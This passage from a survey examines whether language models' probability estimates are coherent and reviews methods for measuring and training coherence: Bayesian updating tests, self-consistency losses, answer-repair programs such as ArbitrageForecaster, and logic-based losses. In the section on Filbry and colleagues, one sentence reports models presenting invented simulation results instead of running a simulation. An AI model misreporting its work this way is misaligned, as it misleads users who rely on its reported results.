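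Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, calculate how much a forecaster could lose in this way. Let D be the largest difference, over all events concerning the thing forecast, between the current probability and the expected later one. With a limit on the forecaster's liability, the largest guaranteed loss is this fraction of its initial wealth:

D / (1 + D)

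In the rain example, D is 0.1 and the fraction is about 9%. Even when D is 1, its maximum, the bettor can be sure of only half.

The argument shows that the present and expected later credences conflict, but not which one to change. Suppose a model gives higher probabilities whenever a user mentions a gut feeling. Raising its present credence to match the expected later one would restore the martingale property, but the error is in the update. Reason and colleagues similarly note that replacing current predictions with expected later ones removes inconsistency but not inaccuracy.

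They also stress that this kind of coherence is local. A model can be coherent about one quantity, after one history and for one kind of new evidence, and still be incoherent when any of these changes. In their experiments, they used predictions from approximate statistical models to choose which data to collect next. Formulas that would agree for a coherent model often led to different choices, but how much harm this did depended mainly on the model's accuracy.

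### Direct answers and hidden causes

Potash tested the law of total probability on seven frontier models in cases where they had to infer the condition from evidence. In one item, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%. The prompt gives each source's track record but doesn't say which kind it is. In separate sessions, the model estimates the chance that the plant will close, the chance that a particular newspaper is careful, and the chance of closure given that the newspaper is careful or careless. The correct answers fit together:

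0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Other items were about faults in a machine or chains of claims with invented names. Potash compared each direct answer with the sum implied by the model's other answers, and measured the gap in log-odds, which is log(c/(1 − c)) for a credence c. Near a credence of 0.5, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

A gap can come from unstable answers or from a stable contradiction. To separate the two, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that…" and "How likely is it that…". Gaps of 0.5, −0.4 and −0.1 average out to zero, which suggests that the model is sensitive to wording but not consistently incoherent. Gaps of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 suggest a contradiction that rewording doesn't remove. The two quantities are estimated as follows:

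noise² = average variance of the gap across wordings

persistent gap² = average of (mean gap over the three wordings)² − noise²/3

The subtraction is necessary because averaging three wordings leaves a third of the noise variance. Without it, a perfectly coherent model with GLM 5.3's noise level of 0.53 would appear to have a persistent gap of about 0.31.

| Model | Average size of gap | Persistent gap | Noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
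|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 1,100 |

The average gap comes from 90 items in one wording. The persistent gap and noise come from a smaller set and give more weight to large gaps, so DeepSeek's persistent gap can exceed its average gap. DeepSeek was almost exact on most items and consistently wrong on a few.

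Gemini and GLM have the same average gap. Averaging several answers would reduce GLM's gap, which comes mostly from noise, but most of Gemini's would remain. The gap that persists after averaging was clearly above zero for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku, though the estimates are imprecise. For example, Opus's 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.14.

These models had little trouble with simpler rules. Their credences in the possible hidden causes typically summed to within 0.02 of 1. They also did well on the law of total probability when a synthetic item stated every number, with average gaps of at most 0.055. The largest gaps, 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku, appeared when the prompt described reliability only in words and the question combined several claims. The errors varied from item to item and had no common direction across models, so a fixed correction wouldn't remove them.

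Five more items concerned the effect of an intervention, such as charging a battery slowly whichever production line it came from. The models' direct answers nearly always matched their own calculations. But on one item, when asked directly, DeepSeek gave 0.6735, the success rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly. Its other answers implied the correct figure of 0.605.

Larger gaps were associated with larger errors in every model, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. When the gap exceeded 0.5, the direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the gap was at most 0.1. Part of this correlation is automatic, as explained in the previous section. The sum was closer to the truth than the direct answer on 64% of Gemini's 25 cases with large gaps, but on only 28% of Haiku's 32. Penalizing the gap would therefore probably improve Gemini's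 direct answers more than Haiku's.

Longer reasoning didn't make the answers more coherent. The two models with the smallest average gaps used the fewest tokens. When the wording of a question changed how long a model reasoned, the length had no clear relation to the gap.

### Updating on new evidence

The law of total probability concerns what a model says about hypothetical evidence. Other studies test what happens when the evidence appears in the prompt. They usually rely on Bayes' theorem, which follows from applying the product rule in both directions. For two competing hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and evidence E,

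c(H₁ given E) / c(H₂ given E) = [c(H₁) / c(H₂)] × [c(E given H₁) / c(E given H₂)]

The last factor is the likelihood ratio. Evidence that is four times as probable under H₁ as under H₂ should multiply the odds by four.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, compared the two sides of this equation using the probabilities that models assign to text. In one example, the evidence is that a speaker prefers reading "social observers", and the hypotheses are that the speaker's favourite author is Jane Austen or William Shakespeare. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the change in log-odds that a model's own likelihoods imply and the change that actually occurs. Over 6,460 comparisons, it rose strongly with model size, ranging from about 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for the largest Llama and Qwen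 models in the study.

Every model updated too little. A high correlation doesn't rule this out, because a model that always moved exactly a third as far as it should would still have a correlation of 1. For Llama 3.1 8B, the slope of actual against expected updates was 0.457. Starting from even odds, a model with this slope would respond to a likelihood ratio of 4 by moving to a credence of about 0.65 instead of 0.80.

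Some of this shortfall may be an artefact, since errors in measuring the likelihoods would also flatten the slope. Imran and colleagues suggest that the shortfall may be related to their evidence phrases being much less probable as text than the hypothesis names. They tested only models with up to about 14 billion parameters and no instruction training, so their results don't show how current assistants behave.

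Newer work also finds inconsistent updating. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared models' updated credences in four fixed hypotheses with the products of the models' own priors and likelihoods. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions* (2025) found that extra information often made models' credences worse, which is a more serious failure than updating too little.

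However, entrenchment, where a model becomes more confident in whatever it already thought, isn't universal. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) followed models as they searched for the best combination of experimental conditions. A separate model estimated their beliefs from their reasoning. One test compared how far the beliefs moved with how much their uncertainty fell. If movement is the squared change in a credence c and uncertainty is c(1 − c), the two amounts are equal on average for a coherent forecaster. For example, going from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2 counts as 0.09 of movement and reduces uncertainty by 0.09. A forecaster that jumps from 0.5 to 0.95 and back has moved a lot without becoming more certain. The results ruled out entrenchment and suggested that the first experimental data overwrote most of the models' initial beliefs.

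Filbry and colleagues found that reasoning and tools greatly affect how closely models match Bayesian answers. They tested models on a game of 20 Questions about animals and on an invented world of protein classes. In 20 Questions, they compared each model's answers with Bayesian updating from its own likelihoods. In the protein world, the prompt supplied all the probabilities, so the task was to calculate correctly. With reasoning switched off, every model departed substantially from the Bayesian answers in both tasks. By the end, each gave the true answer, on average, over 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian agent did.

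Recent models solved the simpler protein problems almost exactly with reasoning switched on. Gemma-4-31B also stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions about animals. When the protein problems had no exact formula, models identified the need for a simulation but reported invented results instead of running one. Given a Python environment, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal agent.

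This is compatible with Potash, who compared longer with shorter reasoning in models that could all reason. A calculation may require some reasoning but not benefit from more. Filbry and colleagues also supplied the whole history in one conversation, whereas Potash's models had to recover the same judgments in separate sessions.

### Training against drift

The martingale property can also serve as a training signal. An early study, *Are Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found that models violated the property when they learned from examples in the prompt. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looked for violations in ordinary multiple-choice questions by asking a model the same question many times in a row, with its earlier answers visible to it. If the property holds, the probabilities for the next answer should equal the average probabilities for any later one. On CommonsenseQA,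 a benchmark of everyday knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled.

Their self-consistency loss trains the model to give the settled probabilities from the start:

loss = −Σ p_later(a) × log p_earlier(a)

The sum runs over the possible answers a. Training treats the later probabilities as a fixed target, so it adjusts only the earlier ones. The loss does not use the correct answer.

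Kim and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B only on CommonsenseQA questions. They then measured drift on 50 questions from CommonsenseQA and two benchmarks not used in training, AI2-ARC (school science) and TinyMMLU (many academic subjects). Drift fell substantially on all three for both models. The improvement therefore carried over to new questions and subjects, but the format and the rule stayed the same. Kim and colleagues didn't test whether the models also became better at negation or the product rule.

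They also prove a theorem about unseen questions, but it assumes that these questions come from the same distribution as the training questions and that a low loss on enough training questions implies a low loss on the unseen ones. The theorem therefore can't explain transfer from everyday knowledge to school science, and the experiment is better evidence for that transfer.

Llama's accuracy stayed within about a percentage point of its ordinary accuracy. The effect on calibration depended on how many independently sampled answers the researchers put in the prompt as a starting point. With five answers, the calibration error fell on all three benchmarks, for example from 0.107 to 0.067 on CommonsenseQA. With one answer, it rose on two of them, for example from 0.125 to 0.194 on AI2-ARC.

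This loss is also limited in what it can teach, because a model's own earlier answers contain no new information about the question. A model that ignored them would therefore satisfy the martingale property perfectly. Less drift means more stable answers, but it doesn't show that the model would respond properly to real evidence.

### Training on exact posteriors

Another approach is to calculate the correct Bayesian answers and train the model to reproduce them. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. One version of Gemma 2 9B was trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, and another on the user's true choices.

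The ideal assistant is sometimes wrong because it has to infer the user's preferences from a few choices, but training on its recommendations produced more Bayesian behaviour than training on the user's true choices. On new conversations, the model trained on recommendations agreed with the assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on true choices. This may be because the true choice in an early round depends on preferences that nobody could yet have inferred, whereas the recommendation reflects only the available evidence. When Tsvilodub and colleagues changed the order of the evidence, both models performed about as well as before, as Bayes' theorem requires. All of these tests used the same flight task.

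Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, cover far more situations. A language model invents a scenario, such as a series of sports matches, and writes a program that describes how the players' hidden abilities produce the results. Running the program gives a full probability distribution for each question, for example about how strong a player is. A smaller model then trains to match the distribution over the whole numbers from 0 to 100:

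loss = −Σ p(k) × log p̂(k)

Here p(k) is the program's probability for the number k and p̂(k) is the model's. One program generates the answers to all the questions about a scenario, so a model that matched them exactly would be coherent on those questions. But if the program misrepresents the scenario, the model would learn probabilities that are coherent but wrong.

The researchers held out whole patterns of evidence from training, such as a player who wins consistently but loses one match. They also trained one version of Llama 3 8B only on sports and tested it on healthcare. Its errors fell substantially on the held-out patterns, and it beat the original model on healthcare. Training on all the domains reduced the errors further. These results are better evidence of transfer than success on reworded training questions, although the same pipeline generated both the training and test scenarios.

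On outside benchmarks, calibration improved most clearly. Llama's calibration error on MMLU fell from 0.281 to 0.112, while its accuracy rose only from 60.0% to 61.2%. Training on each distribution's average instead of the full distribution reduced the calibration error only to 0.216, so the information about uncertainty helped. But these measures don't test whether answers to related questions obey the product rule or the law of total probability.

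Zhang and colleagues also tested their models on the flight task, which requires Bayesian updating and which the models weren't trained on. Llama's accuracy rose only from 37.8% to 39.3%, where random guessing would give about 33%. Its average logarithmic penalty fell from 2.91 to 1.25, still worse than the 1.10 it would have scored by giving each flight a probability of one third. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the model becoming less overconfident, and there is little sign that it learned to infer a user's preferences.

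## Correcting the answers without changing the model

A program can make a model's answers consistent without changing the model. It collects the answers to several related questions, adjusts them until they obey the consistency rules, and gives the user the adjusted versions. This affects only the questions that someone runs through the program, so anyone who queries the model directly will get the old contradictions. Correcting answers this way still shows how much the consistency rules can achieve on their own, which is useful to know before building them into training.

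### Early systems for yes/no answers

The first systems of this kind worked with yes/no answers. In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) stored a question-answering model's answers about 85 animals and plants, along with 2,612 constraints such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail" and "nothing is both a bird and a fish". A solver then flipped answers to minimise the total penalty for broken constraints and flipped answers, where flipping an answer added more if the model had been confident in it. For example, the model's answers included both "a pine is a plant" and "a pine is a vertebrate". Flipping the first would have clashed with "a pine is a tree", so the solver flipped the second.

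The share of applicable constraints that the answers satisfied rose from 72.5% to 96.0%, and accuracy rose from 69.3 to 85.8 on the F1 scale, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true statements answered "yes". But this isn't good evidence that consistency alone improves accuracy, because the constraints contained facts about the world. The original model answered "yes" far too often, and a rule that nothing is both a dog and a bird corrects many such errors directly. The solver also made new mistakes, such as replacing a correct answer with the claim that a rat is a cat, because rats have tails and catch mice.

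*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) introduces ConCoRD, a system that replaces handwritten constraints with a second model's estimates of whether one answer implies or contradicts another. On the BeliefBank questions, it raised F1 from 0.831 to 0.914, compared with 0.862 using the handwritten constraints. The second model may have contributed knowledge of its own.

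### How ArbitrageForecaster works

Paleka and colleagues built a program called ArbitrageForecaster that repairs probabilities using only the rules of probability. To answer a question A, it takes four steps:

1. It generates related questions, such as the negation of A or a paraphrase.
2. It asks the model for a probability for each question separately.
3. It replaces these probabilities with the consistent ones that would give a bettor the largest guaranteed profit at moving prices.
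4. It returns the new probability for A and discards the others.

For two paraphrases, the third step averages the answers in log-odds. Answers of 0.7 and 0.4 both become 0.555, close to their ordinary average of 0.55. The difference is larger when one answer is near certainty. Answers of 0.98 and 0.5 both become 0.875, whereas their ordinary average is 0.74. For negation, the program first converts the credence in "not A" to the implied credence in A, then averages in the same way.

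The program can also apply several rules in turn, giving more weight to an answer that already combines several others. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to A, 0.4 to "not A" and 0.7 to a paraphrase of A. The negation implies 0.6 for A, so the first repair gives 0.55. That number combines two answers, so it counts twice when the program combines it with 0.7, and the result is 0.60. Without the extra weight, the result would be 0.63, and the last rule would have too much influence.

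Even when the program applies only one rule, its final answers can violate that rule. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to its paraphrase, and 0.7 to the paraphrase of the paraphrase. When a user asks the first question, the program combines 0.5 and 0.6 and returns 0.55, and for the second it combines 0.6 and 0.7 and returns 0.65. The two answers are still 0.10 apart because the program used a different pair each time.

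One remedy is to apply the program to its own output. If a fourth wording gets 0.6, the results are:

| Wording | Original answer | After one repair | After two repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Second | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The gap has now halved. After two repairs, each answer draws on three wordings, and neighbouring wordings share two of them. More repairs increase the overlap. Paleka and colleagues prove that the inconsistency approaches zero as the number of repairs grows, if the model's answers converge along the chain of paraphrases to a value other than 0 or 1. Negation is easier to repair because negating a question twice gives nearly the original question, so the repairs of A and "not A" use almost the same two answers.

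But recursion is expensive. Applying all ten rules in Paleka and colleagues' study takes 49 model calls per question, and each further level multiplies that by 49. They estimate that with gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, one level would cost about $0.02 per question and four levels about $2,500. Recursion also makes no sense for some rules, because repairing a conditional question with further conditional questions produces forms like "P given (Q given R)", which have no meaning in probability theory.

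### Results with gpt-4o-mini

Because of the cost, Paleka and colleagues tried only a few combinations, all with gpt-4o-mini. They repaired negation, paraphrase, or both, to a depth of up to four. They also applied the expected-evidence rule up to four times in sequence, with a new related question each time. The table gives the average arbitrage profit at moving prices on questions generated from news articles, before any repair and after the fourth level or round:

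| Rule tested | No repair | Negation repaired | Paraphrase repaired | Both repaired | Expected evidence repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and not A sum to 1 | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrases get equal credences | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| A is no likelier than what it implies | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
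| Limits on "A and B" | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Limits on "A or B" | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| c(A) + c(B) = c(A or B) + c(A and B) | 0.017 | 0.035 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| c(A or B) = c(A) + c(B and not A) | 0.053 | 0.107 | 0.048 | 0.083 | 0.035 |
| Product rule for two events | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.040 |
| Product rule for three events | 0.084 | 0.136 | 0.079 | 0.115 | 0.044 |
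| All rules together | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

Each repair improved consistency with the rule it targeted, and repairing for negation and paraphrase together improved consistency with both. Paleka and colleagues found no reliable improvement in forecasting accuracy or in consistency with the rules they hadn't targeted.

Negation repair had the worst side effects. It reduced the failure rate on negation checks from 43% to 9%, but the failure rate on checks of the limits for "A and B" rose from 20% to 65%. One possible reason is that the model handles the negations of complex questions badly. Suppose it gives 0.3 to A and 0.7 to its negation, 0.2 to B and 0.8 to its negation, but 0.1 to "A and B" and 0.5 to its negation. The first two pairs need no repair. Repair changes the third to 0.25 and 0.75, which makes "A and B"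 more likely than B, although the original answers were within that limit.

The Brier score also got worse, rising from 0.185 to 0.204 after a single negation repair. This suggests that the model answered negated questions less accurately than the original ones. An ordinary average of two forecasts can't have a worse Brier score than the average of their scores, so if the program had taken ordinary averages, the forecasts implied by the negated questions would need a score of at least 0.223 to produce this result. Log-odds averages don't obey this bound exactly, but the explanation is probably the same.

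None of this contradicts the dominance theorem. The repair guarantees a better total logarithmic score for A and "not A" together, whereas Paleka and colleagues measured the Brier score of A alone. If the model answers A well and "not A" badly, most of the improvement is in the answer to "not A", which the program discards.

The expected-evidence repair is a partial exception to the negative conclusion. It reduced the average violation of every rule, including the product rules, and improved the Brier score by about 6%. But the share of negation checks that failed rose from 43% to 53%, so the repair seems to have shrunk the large violations while creating more small ones. The improvement in accuracy may have little to do with consistency. After four rounds, each answer combines 13 forecasts, and Yuan and colleagues improved the Brier score by a similar percentage by averaging ten runs of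 the same question. Paleka and colleagues didn't compare the repair with a plain average of 13 forecasts of the same question.

They also never tried repairing all ten rules together, or either product rule, whose violations correlated most strongly with inaccuracy across models. The experiments therefore show that repairing one or two simple rules can fail to help an older model, but they don't show whether a broader repair would help a newer one.

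### Better Brier scores and fewer correct answers

As a baseline for training experiments, Dragonevskiy tested a simpler repair: moving the untrained model's answers in each pair of related propositions to the nearest consistent values. The 206 pairs concerned real facts that were not in the training data. Each pair was either a proposition and its negation or two paraphrases of the same question. Accuracy, the share of answers on the correct side of 0.5, rose from 0.527 to 0.612 on the negation pairs but fell from 0.500 to 0.468 on the paraphrase pairs.

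Dragonevskiy says that forcing two paraphrases to agree pulled a near-chance estimate further from the truth. That can't be right if distance from the truth means total squared error. For a pair, the nearest consistent values are the projection in the dominance theorem, so correcting a pair must have improved its total Brier score. As explained earlier, though, the number of answers on the correct side of 0.5 can fall even when the Brier score improves. On a negation pair, that number can also rise. Suppose a model gives 0.80 to a true statement and 0.60 to its negation. The repair changes these to 0.60 and 0.40, which improves the total Brier score from 0.40 to 0.32 and puts both answers on the correct side of 0.5 instead of one.

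Negation pairs and paraphrase pairs also differ in which errors a repair can remove. A model that tends to say "yes" to everything gets one answer right in each negation pair. After the repair, it says "yes" only to the statement it originally found more likely, so both answers are right if it ranked the two correctly. An accuracy of 0.612 means that it ranked about 61% of the pairs correctly. With paraphrases, a bias towards "yes" shifts both answers in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove it. If the two answers fall on opposite sides of 0.5, the one further from 0.5 determines which side the average falls on, and accuracy drops if that answer is usually wrong.

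The drop on paraphrases amounts to fewer than 14 of the 412 answers, so it could easily be due to chance. The gain on negation pairs is more convincing, but it comes from a model that was barely better than guessing.

### Deciding which answer to change

A consistency rule can show that two answers conflict but not which one is wrong. Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with their election example, where the credences are 0.40 for a win by at least 1% and 0.50 for a win by at least 5%. Projection changes both to 0.45. If the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, both forecasts improve. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, the first forecast was exactly right before projection and is 0.05 too high afterward.

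Their solution is to train a second, smaller model to revise forecasts using the reasoning behind them. The original forecasts come from a GPT-5.1 system with access to news searches, which is left unchanged. For each question, the second model reads the forecasts and reasoning for a group of related questions and gives a new probability. Its training loss combines the Brier score on questions with known outcomes, an incoherence penalty, and a penalty for moving far from the original forecasts.

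On questions published after both models' training data ended, this improved the Brier score by 9.3% and reduced violations of the three rules Yuan and colleagues tested by 82% to 90%. When they removed the reasoning and left only the questions and probabilities, the improvement in the Brier score dropped to 2.7%, about the same as the 2.8% from plain projection, which requires no training. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore depended on information that the probabilities alone don't contain.

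The revised forecasts for negated questions improved by 20%, about twice as much as those for the original questions. This fits the explanation suggested above for gpt-4o-mini's results, that models answer negated questions less accurately and so have more room to improve on them.

### Implications for training

ArbitrageForecaster's failure to improve consistency on other rules doesn't show that training would fail too. The program combines existing answers without changing how the model produces them. If the model handles "not both" incorrectly, it will make the same mistake on the next question. Training could correct how the model handles the phrase, which would improve many answers that were never corrected directly. Because every answer depends on the same parameters, training could also make other answers worse, a risk that combining answers doesn't carry.

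The accuracy results are a more direct warning about training. An incoherence penalty uses the same information as a repair, so it is just as hard to tell which answer should change. If a model answers negated questions less accurately than ordinary ones, a negation penalty on its own is likely to pull the better answers towards the worse ones. Training can avoid this if it also scores some answers against known truths, because the model can then learn which kinds of question it tends to get wrong.

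Paleka and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by training a model on the output of a recursive ArbitrageForecaster. They compare this to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned from the results of its own search. The benefit would depend on the quality of the repaired forecasts. For gpt-4o-mini, the original forecasts had a Brier score of 0.185. The negation repairs worsened it to 0.201, while the expected-evidence repairs improved it to 0.173. It would therefore make sense to test a repair on questions with known answers before using its output as training data.

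## Training on a fixed list of consistency rules

In this method, the trainer chooses a list of consistency rules, such as negation or implication, and fills each one with propositions to get groups of related questions. Gradient descent then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the violations in its answers. The list stays the same throughout training, unlike in methods where a second model searches for new violations.

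The simplest version adds an incoherence penalty to another loss, the anchor:

total loss = anchor + λ × incoherence penalty

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. The anchor is necessary because the penalty alone has trivial solutions. For negation and paraphrase, one is to always answer 50%, as described earlier. Another is to answer 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it, whatever the facts are. The anchor scores some of the answers against known truths, which gives both solutions a higher loss.

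The other version trains the model on repaired answers. If it gives 0.7 to A and 0.5 to not A, the nearest coherent pair is 0.6 and 0.4, and these numbers become fixed targets:

loss = (c(A) − 0.6)² + (c(not A) − 0.4)²

At first, this loss and the squared penalty push the two credences in the same direction. But the penalty is zero for any pair that sums to 1, including 0.5 and 0.5, while this loss is zero only for the repaired pair. Fixed targets therefore prevent collapse even when no truth values are known, though the model also learns any errors the repair didn't correct.

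Most of the experiments below train models for something close to probabilistic coherence, such as consistent yes/no answers or agreement between two wordings. Their transfer results are therefore limited evidence about probabilistic coherence itself.

### Self-training in an artificial language

Language models can contradict themselves even if every text they learn from is internally consistent. *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* (Betz and Richardson, 2022) traces some of these contradictions to the way a model combines many authors. Suppose three authors order three towns from south to north as P, Q, R, then Q, R, P, and finally R, P, Q. Two of the three place P south of Q, two place Q south of R, and two place R south of P. A model that follows the majority on each sentence will therefore give a circular ordering. XLM-RoBERTa gave one for real cities,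 placing Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw.

In this example, credences that match the share of authors supporting each claim would be coherent, because giving each of the three orderings a weight of 1/3 yields those credences. The contradiction appears only when the model turns the shares into yes/no verdicts. Shares can also be incoherent if authors leave out some of their claims. If each author mentions only one of the three majority claims, every claim has the support of everyone who discusses it, and a model that gives all three a credence of 1 is incoherent.

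Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, tested this kind of training on 60 small models. They simulated groups of 15 authors with consistent opinions about the order of up to 200 items. Each group wrote 100,000 texts in a language whose sentences say only that one item comes before or after another. The researchers then trained a separate T5 model, which learns by filling gaps in text, from scratch on each group's texts. To measure a model's credence that one item comes before another, they hid the relation word and took the probability the model gave to "before".

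Each model then went through 300 steps of self-training. At each step it generated new texts, starting from sentences to which it already assigned high probability, and trained on the most probable ones. The loss contained no consistency rule, so the models could become consistent only through the texts. The original collection often spelled out arguments such as "P is before Q, Q is before R, so P is before R", and the models learned to continue in the same way. For every ten sentences of its own, a model also trained on four from the original collection, to limit drift from that data.

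Self-training brought the models closer to the product rule, which Betz and Richardson tested by checking whether c(A given B) × c(B) equals c(B given A) × c(A). Here "A given B" means that the prompt already contains B. The models also became less sensitive to the order of the sentences in the prompt. The loss included neither requirement, so this is evidence of transfer to new patterns over the same vocabulary. But the language has only two relation words, and Betz and Richardson leave open whether models trained on natural language would improve in the same way.

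Betz and Richardson's other measures are weaker evidence of coherence. The models satisfied the negation rule from the start because "before" and "after" were competing answers to a single prompt, so their probabilities had to add up to nearly 1. Violations of transitivity, which had affected more than 15% of the tested cases in some models, became rarer. But the test required c(P before R) to be at least c(P before Q) × c(Q before R), which Betz and Richardson acknowledge is not a law of probability. The credences in the example of the three towns (2/3, 2/3 and 1/3) are coherent but fail the test because 1/3 is less than 4/9.

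The study also shows that training on a single fact can harm coherence elsewhere. Betz and Richardson gave each model a sentence that contradicted something all its authors had agreed on. When they included this sentence in continued self-training, the models accepted it and stayed about as coherent as before. When they trained models on the sentence alone, the models also accepted it, but violated both the probability rules and the logical rules far more often.

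### Maximising the chance that a rule holds

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, put the rules directly into the loss. They treat each credence as the chance that the model will judge a statement true, and calculate the chance that all the judgments together obey the rule:

loss = −log P(the rule holds)

"A implies B" fails only if A is true and B is false, so the rule holds with probability 1 − c(A) × (1 − c(B)). If a model gives 0.8 to "a daffodil is a flower" and 0.5 to "a daffodil is mortal", this probability is 0.6 and the loss is 0.51. The number of true/false combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of statements in a rule. Calanzone and colleagues avoid listing them by converting each rule into a compact formula, which takes about 2.5 milliseconds.

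This loss also has trivial solutions, because a model can satisfy every implication by denying every "if" part or affirming every "then" part. Calanzone and colleagues therefore add the known truth value of A to the rule "if A then B". When A is true, the model can satisfy the rule only by judging both A and B true, and the loss becomes −log c(A) − log c(B). This is the same loss one would use to teach the model A and B as separate facts, so here the rule mainly produces more labelled facts.

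The loss also differs from an incoherence penalty because it multiplies the credences as if the judgments were independent. For negation, it is

loss = −log [c(A) × (1 − c(not A)) + (1 − c(A)) × c(not A)]

| Credences in A and not A | Sum | This loss | Squared incoherence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
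| 1 and 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The incoherent pair in the third row has a lower loss than the coherent pairs above it. Only complete certainty brings the loss to zero, so a model that minimized it perfectly could never give a claim a 70% probability. Calanzone and colleagues accordingly measure the consistency of yes/no answers. Their results show whether logical consistency transfers, but don't test whether coherent uncertainty does.

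### Transfer to new facts

The main experiments use BeliefBank, the collection of facts about animals and plants from the previous section. The training set has 1,072 facts about seven things, including an albatross, a daffodil and a computer. The test set has 12,636 facts about 85 others, such as a baboon and an oak. Both sets use the same general rules, such as "if X is a bird, X can fly".

Calanzone and colleagues first trained Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters, on the truth values of some facts and on rules connecting those facts to others. On the new animals and plants, its F1 score for all facts rose from 0.81 to 0.96, and the share of implications it satisfied rose from 0.83 to 0.99. ConCoRD, the program that corrects answers afterwards, reached 0.91 on both measures.

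This is clear transfer to new facts, but the rules gave the model knowledge as well as consistency. A comparison model trained on the same labelled facts without the rules learned to label almost everything false, since only about 10% of the facts were true, and its F1 score fell to 0.03. The difference nearly disappeared when the comparison model also trained on a random 10% of all the labelled facts, including ones the rules could have supplied. Its F1 score was then 0.91, compared with 0.89 for a model that also trained on the rules, and it satisfied 90% of the implications, compared with 93%.

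A second test used ConceptNet, a large database of everyday knowledge. Calanzone and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on the properties of six broad classes, such as dogs and boats, and tested it on 432 narrower classes that share those properties. The F1 score rose from 0.21 to 0.72, and consistency on negation rose from 0.26 to 0.42. But the test included only properties that the narrower classes have, so a model could raise its F1 score by answering "yes" more often.

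### Transfer to new rules

To see whether learning one rule helps with others, Calanzone and colleagues trained separate versions of Llama 2 7B on negation, on implication with known facts, and on both. They also tested reverse implication: if being a bird implies being an animal, then not being an animal implies not being a bird. The table gives the F1 score on the 85 test subjects and the share of cases in which the model's own answers satisfied each rule, averaged over four ways of asking.

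| Training | Facts (F1) | Negation | Implication | Reverse implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Labelled facts only | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Negation | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| Implication | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Both rules | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

Training on one rule made the model much less consistent on the other. After training on implication, the model got nearly all the plain facts right but gave the same answer to a statement and its negation 99% of the time. It answered as if "not" were absent, presumably because none of the correct answers in its training had depended on the word. Training on negation alone reduced consistency on implication from 0.45 to 0.14.

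Training on both rules improved all four scores, though the model did worse on facts and implication than when it trained on implication alone. The rise in reverse implication is a weak case of transfer to a new rule, because the combined loss already covers A, B and their negations, and any yes/no answers that obey the two trained rules on those four statements must also obey reverse implication. On ConceptNet, where the combined training was less successful, consistency on reverse implication fell from 0.84 to 0.59.

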